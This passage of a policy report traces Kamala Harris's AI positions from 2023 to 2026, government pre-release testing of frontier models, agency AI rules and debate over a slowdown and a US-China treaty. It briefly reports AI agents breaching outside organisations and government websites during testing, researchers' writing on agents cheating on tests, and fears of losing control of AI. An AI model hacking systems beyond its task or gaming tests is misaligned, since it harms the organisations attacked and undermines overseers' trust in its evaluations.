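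The center, formerly the institute Harris announced, has a small formal role under the order. The order requires officials to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, but does not mention the center. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the assessments may build on the center's existing evaluations.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a second model, Fable. The center appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer concludes that people close to the president made the decision and that the center's findings had little influence on it. The government let Anthropic restore access on 1 July. OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a wide release on 8 July.

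Critics on the left and the right concluded that the system was voluntary only in name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that Trump took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) considers the arrangement worse than formal licensing, because a company cannot easily see or dispute an informal demand. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) also objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. The critics have a strong case, because any developer would think hard before refusing a test after the action against Anthropic.

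How the system now works is unclear, because officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate, public White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. The accord provides for independent audits but, like the promises of 2023, is voluntary.

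### Rules for agencies, norms for armies and money from foundations

The draft rules for federal agencies dealt most directly with the kind of harm in Harris's four examples. The White House proposed that agencies assess the effects of AI before using it in areas such as health, benefits and policing, and offer people a way to appeal. Harris announced the final version on 28 March 2024. She said that a veterans' hospital that wanted to use AI in diagnosis would first have to show that the system did not produce racially biased results. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI systems concerned, unless they obtained an extension or waiver.

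Trump's budget office replaced these rules on 3 April 2025 but kept much of their structure. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, keep a human in charge and provide a way to appeal. The new version dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and people's right to opt for a human decision in some cases. Of everything Harris announced in London, this measure has probably protected ordinary people most. But the rules bind only federal agencies, so they would not stop a private insurer from relying on a faulty algorithm.

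The declaration on military AI dates from February 2023. Its signatories promise to follow the laws of war, train their personnel, test their systems rigorously and build in safeguards. Harris said in London that 30 countries had joined the United States, but the fact sheet lists 31 by name, so 31 is the better figure. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. It is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has joined, so it mainly affects armies that were already inclined to be careful.

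The ten foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, committed more than $200 million to AI that serves workers, consumers and marginalised communities. The White House gave no deadline and no breakdown by foundation, so it is difficult to check how much of the money was new or whether the foundations have spent it. In October 2025, six of the ten joined other funders in pledging $500 million over five years for similar purposes, through a program called Humanity AI.

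Harris's fact sheet also promised action against scammers who imitate voices with AI. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law bans unsolicited robocalls that use such voices.

### Who should handle which harms

In practice, even under Biden, the institute mostly tested for security risks and left present harms to the budget office, the communications regulator, Congress and the courts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the focus has since shifted further, from making AI follow human values to protecting systems from attack. This has also left out one of the largest dangers, loss of control, which the current task list does not mention. The list includes "covert, malicious behavior" only for adversaries' systems, although the AI agents that hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 were American. The center's researchers have at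 least written about AI agents that cheat on tests.

There is a good case for a specialised institute. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a bioweapon, and some of the work requires secret information. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner describes the center as an "early alert system", a job a small team can do well. Wrongful denials of care, by contrast, depend less on the model than on how an insurer or agency uses it, and a health regulator understands that better than a hacking expert does. The British institute is also narrow, and Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding several flaws in their latest models but credit the American center with none. Funding may explain this difference better than focus does, since the two have similar specialties.

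The case for a broader institute is that regulators of housing, health and employment rarely have staff who can test a model. The 2023 plan sensibly had the institute develop the methods and left the rules to the regulators. NIST's facial recognition study shows that the agency can do such work on bias without any power to punish. Leaving present harms to other bodies is reasonable as long as they have the technical help they need, but since 2025 providing that help has no longer been part of the center's job.

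## What Harris has asked of companies, Congress and other countries

In 2023 Harris asked Congress to pass AI laws and said that safety need not hinder innovation. By September 2026 she wanted to slow the development of frontier AI and was calling for a treaty with China.

### Her case for regulation in 2023

American law already covers many harms from AI. A lender whose software discriminates can break the law even if that law doesn't mention algorithms, and Harris reminded companies of this in London. But most such laws apply only after someone is harmed. They do not require a developer to check, before releasing a model, whether it can help design a bioweapon.

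The voluntary commitments filled part of that gap, because the companies promised to test their systems in advance. Harris doubted that promises would be enough, and in the passage on profit that Transformer quotes, she appealed to history without giving an example. Her argument does not depend on executives being bad. A company that delays a product for safety bears the cost of the delay alone and may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. A law that applies to both companies removes that disadvantage.

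In London, she did not name a bill or say whether she wanted licences, compulsory tests or stricter liability. Congress passed no general AI law while she was in office. She wanted the United States and its allies to apply existing international rules to AI and to write new ones.

Harris is partly right to call safety versus innovation a "false choice". Strict rules can help an industry, as they have in aviation, where passengers fly partly because they trust the inspectors. But compulsory tests cost money and delay some products, so a country that has both safety and innovation must still decide how much of one to give up for the other.

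### The 2024 campaign and the year after

Harris said little about AI as the Democratic nominee. At the party's convention in August 2024, she promised to "make sure that we lead the world into the future" on AI. The line, which Mondaq quotes, does not mention safety. GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?* counted three references to AI in the party platform, including one about research and jobs and another about military technology. At a fundraiser in New York that September, Harris said she would encourage AI while protecting consumers and investors.

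Trump's side took a clearer position than Harris, promising to repeal Biden's executive order, which it said hindered innovation (Fortune, 2024). Harris's campaign did little to publicize her experience with AI, which Chakravorti argued was substantial but not widely known in *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI*.

In March 2025, two months after leaving office, Harris spoke at HumanX, an AI industry conference. She warned that the United States was losing "this very specific moment in time" to lead on innovation and on global stability and safety, according to Tech Brew (2025). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who spoke in a separate session, also wanted Congress to act soon, but his concern was that the states would otherwise create a patchwork of laws. He and Harris may not have wanted the same federal law, since one meant mainly to replace state laws could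 be weaker than the laws it replaced.

At Fortune's conference for women in business in October 2025, Harris spoke of the "risks and harms" of unchecked AI (Fortune, *Kamala Harris voices concern over "risks and harms" of unchecked AI*, 2025).

### The call to slow down

Pressure to slow AI development grew quickly in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning of existential risk, and how the news spread widely online. AI companies also disclosed that their agents had breached more outside systems during testing, including government websites. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

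Harris joined the call within days, in a post on X. The Korean newspaper Herald Economy's *“AI속도 늦춰야” 오바마·해리스까지 가세…2028 美대선 쟁점 되나* (2026) reports these demands:

- a slower pace of frontier AI development, which she considered alarmingly fast, to give rules and safeguards time to catch up;
- a federal body to oversee AI, which Congress would create;
- an international treaty on AI, which President Trump would pursue.

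Pinedo (2026), in *Kamala Harris viciously mocked with resurfaced bumbling 'two words' explanation of AI*, specifies that she wanted the treaty with China.

These demands extend her 2023 argument about promises. If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI can overtake it. A federal body could hold all American developers to the same pace, and a treaty could do the same for Chinese ones. Much depends on how long the slowdown would last and what powers the new body would have, which Herald Economy does not report. The government's existing testing center cannot stop a release, so a second body with the same limits would add little.

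Her demand for a slowdown is also the clearest change in her position. In July 2023 she said that government should not "in any way slow down innovation" that improves people's lives. Hospitals and schools could still use existing models during a slowdown, but more capable models might produce new medicines sooner, which was one of the benefits she named in London. A slowdown would delay some of those gains, so her 2026 position accepts a trade-off that she had played down with the phrase "false choice".

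Part of what she wanted happened without a law. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI joined Anthropic's pledge that month and paused training of its most capable models. But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could resume training whenever it liked.

After her post, people again shared a July 2023 clip in which Harris explained that AI is "two letters" and stands for artificial intelligence. Pinedo reported the mockery for Fox News. Her explanation was clumsy, but it is irrelevant to whether slowing frontier AI or seeking a treaty is a good idea.

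### Three existential dangers

On 14 October 2026 Harris spoke at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. She called three dangers of AI existential: threats to cybersecurity, weapons that use AI, and the loss of human control over AI systems. According to *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, she wanted governments and companies to act immediately. "My concern is that the window is shutting," she said, adding that guardrails would be possible only if AI developers were "at the table".

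She also urged Washington to work with Beijing on international rules and standards, and called for "healthy and robust competition, but not conflict". In London she had spoken mainly of working with allies and partners. Rules and standards are a smaller request than the treaty in her September post, though they could be a step towards one.

She has added loss of control to her list, which in London included only deliberate attacks. "AI-enabled weapons" is also a wider category than the bioweapons she named there, since it could include drones that choose their own targets.

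Her reported use of "existential" has also narrowed. In London she applied the word to one man's loss of health coverage, but in the Seoul report it refers only to large-scale dangers. That is closer to how researchers use it, although most cyberattacks and weapons would still fall far short of their definition.

The evidence supports a change of emphasis, and Harris has certainly added a danger, but it is too early to conclude that she has stopped caring about present harms. Neither Herald Economy nor The Straits Times reports her saying anything in autumn 2026 about deepfakes, wrongful arrests or denied care. However, the Seoul report is short, and much of it concerns tariffs, shipbuilding and North Korea, so the reporter may have left out other harms she raised. A year earlier she was still speaking of "harms" as well as "risks".

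The agent breaches are a good reason for adding it, because they made loss of control much easier to take seriously than in 2023. Politics may also have played a part. Harris was campaigning for Democrats before the midterm elections, and she told the Seoul audience she had not decided whether to run for president in 2028.

### The administration's objections

Trump rejected the warnings almost at once, telling reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were raising things that "won't happen" (Associated Press, *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). He accepted that AI needs some regulation but gave no specifics. He worried most about the United States losing its lead over China, and argued that winning the competition would itself help deal with the risks. He later called the warnings a "HOAX" and said that he was "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI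 needs" (Colvin, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, 2026).

Trump is entitled to doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen, since nobody can be sure, but his flat prediction that it won't needs better support than he gave, particularly after AI agents had already hacked outside organisations. His own government had thought Anthropic's Mythos dangerous enough to force its withdrawal in June. If the president is the only guardrail, the country's protection depends on one man's judgement and ends when he leaves office.

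Vice President JD Vance has made a more substantial case against excessive AI regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House presented its safety accord with AI companies on 29 September, he praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. He had explained his reasons at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, arguing that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when large established companies ask for safety rules, the government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the companies.

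Vance's question about established companies is a good one, and it became more pressing in 2026, when Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for more government oversight. A large developer can afford lawyers and tests that might bankrupt a small one. A slowdown could also protect whichever companies were ahead when it began. Congress could avoid some of these problems by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, which few small companies can afford to build. The voluntary accords Vance prefers have a similar weakness, because the government negotiates them with the same large companies.

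Harris and Vance both think government should talk to AI developers, but they disagree about whether the developers' promises should become law.

### Would a slowdown help China?

The most serious objection to her proposal is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China could build the most capable systems first and gain a military and economic advantage. The United States would then have less influence over how anyone uses the technology, including how safely.

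The American lead is small enough to make this a concern. In May 2026 a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that by 3 December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. The estimates use different methods, but by either one, a long pause by one side could erase the lead.

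Some people reject the premise that China would race ahead. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls this premise one of the biggest misunderstandings about the United States and China. He may be right, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if American developers advanced more slowly. How much this would slow China is uncertain.

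Another reply is that the two governments could slow down together, since neither would benefit from a system that nobody can control. Before talks between them in September, the left-leaning Center for American Progress urged Washington to raise loss of control and discuss moderating the speed of development, but warned against expecting a treaty at once. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, asked Trump to negotiate an agreement and noted that President Xi Jinping had recently shown interest in a joint effort.

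Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that an AI safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, the lead gives Washington its bargaining power, and giving up that lead before an agreement would be a mistake. But his remark also shows that the administration thought China would negotiate.

A treaty would need inspection as well as goodwill, because each side would have to know that the other was not secretly training a stronger model. Very large data centres are hard to hide, but better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect, can make a model stronger without a new building.

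The objection is therefore much stronger against a slowdown by one country than against an agreed one. Neither Herald Economy nor Pinedo reports whether Harris wanted American companies to slow down before China had agreed to do the same. Waiting for a treaty might delay the slowdown by years, which fits badly with her warning that time is short. But if American companies slowed down first, the United States would risk part of its lead in the hope that China followed. A short slowdown might be worth that risk, because the United States could reverse it if China did not respond.

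By late 2026 Trump had taken two steps towards the talks she wanted, though neither commits anyone to slow AI development. After Xi's visit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

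### Other Democrats and the next Congress

Several politicians on the left went further than Harris. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to halt frontier research and ban the use of AI to deny medical care. The ban on denying care addresses Harris's London example of the old man more directly than any of her reported demands of 2026.

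Representative Ro Khanna's plan was more specific than hers. According to Semafor, it included certification of new models, a new federal agency, and liability and criminal penalties for companies. Senator Jon Ossoff came closest to her position, calling for legislation, inspectors in laboratories and a treaty. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania wanted independent oversight under federal rules. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster use of a California law that provides for oversight and "kill switches" to shut systems down. Barack Obama asked for laws on safety, jobs and the effects on children, and Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026) describes him as also supporting a slowdown.

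Some Republicans agreed with them. Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's opponent in Michigan, also called for slower development so that government could catch up. But Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills.

In Seoul, Harris predicted that Democrats would win the House and had a "very good shot" at the Senate. Democrats won both in November and take control in January 2027. They could then pass a bill to create the oversight body she asked for, but Trump could veto it. Only he can open negotiations on a treaty.
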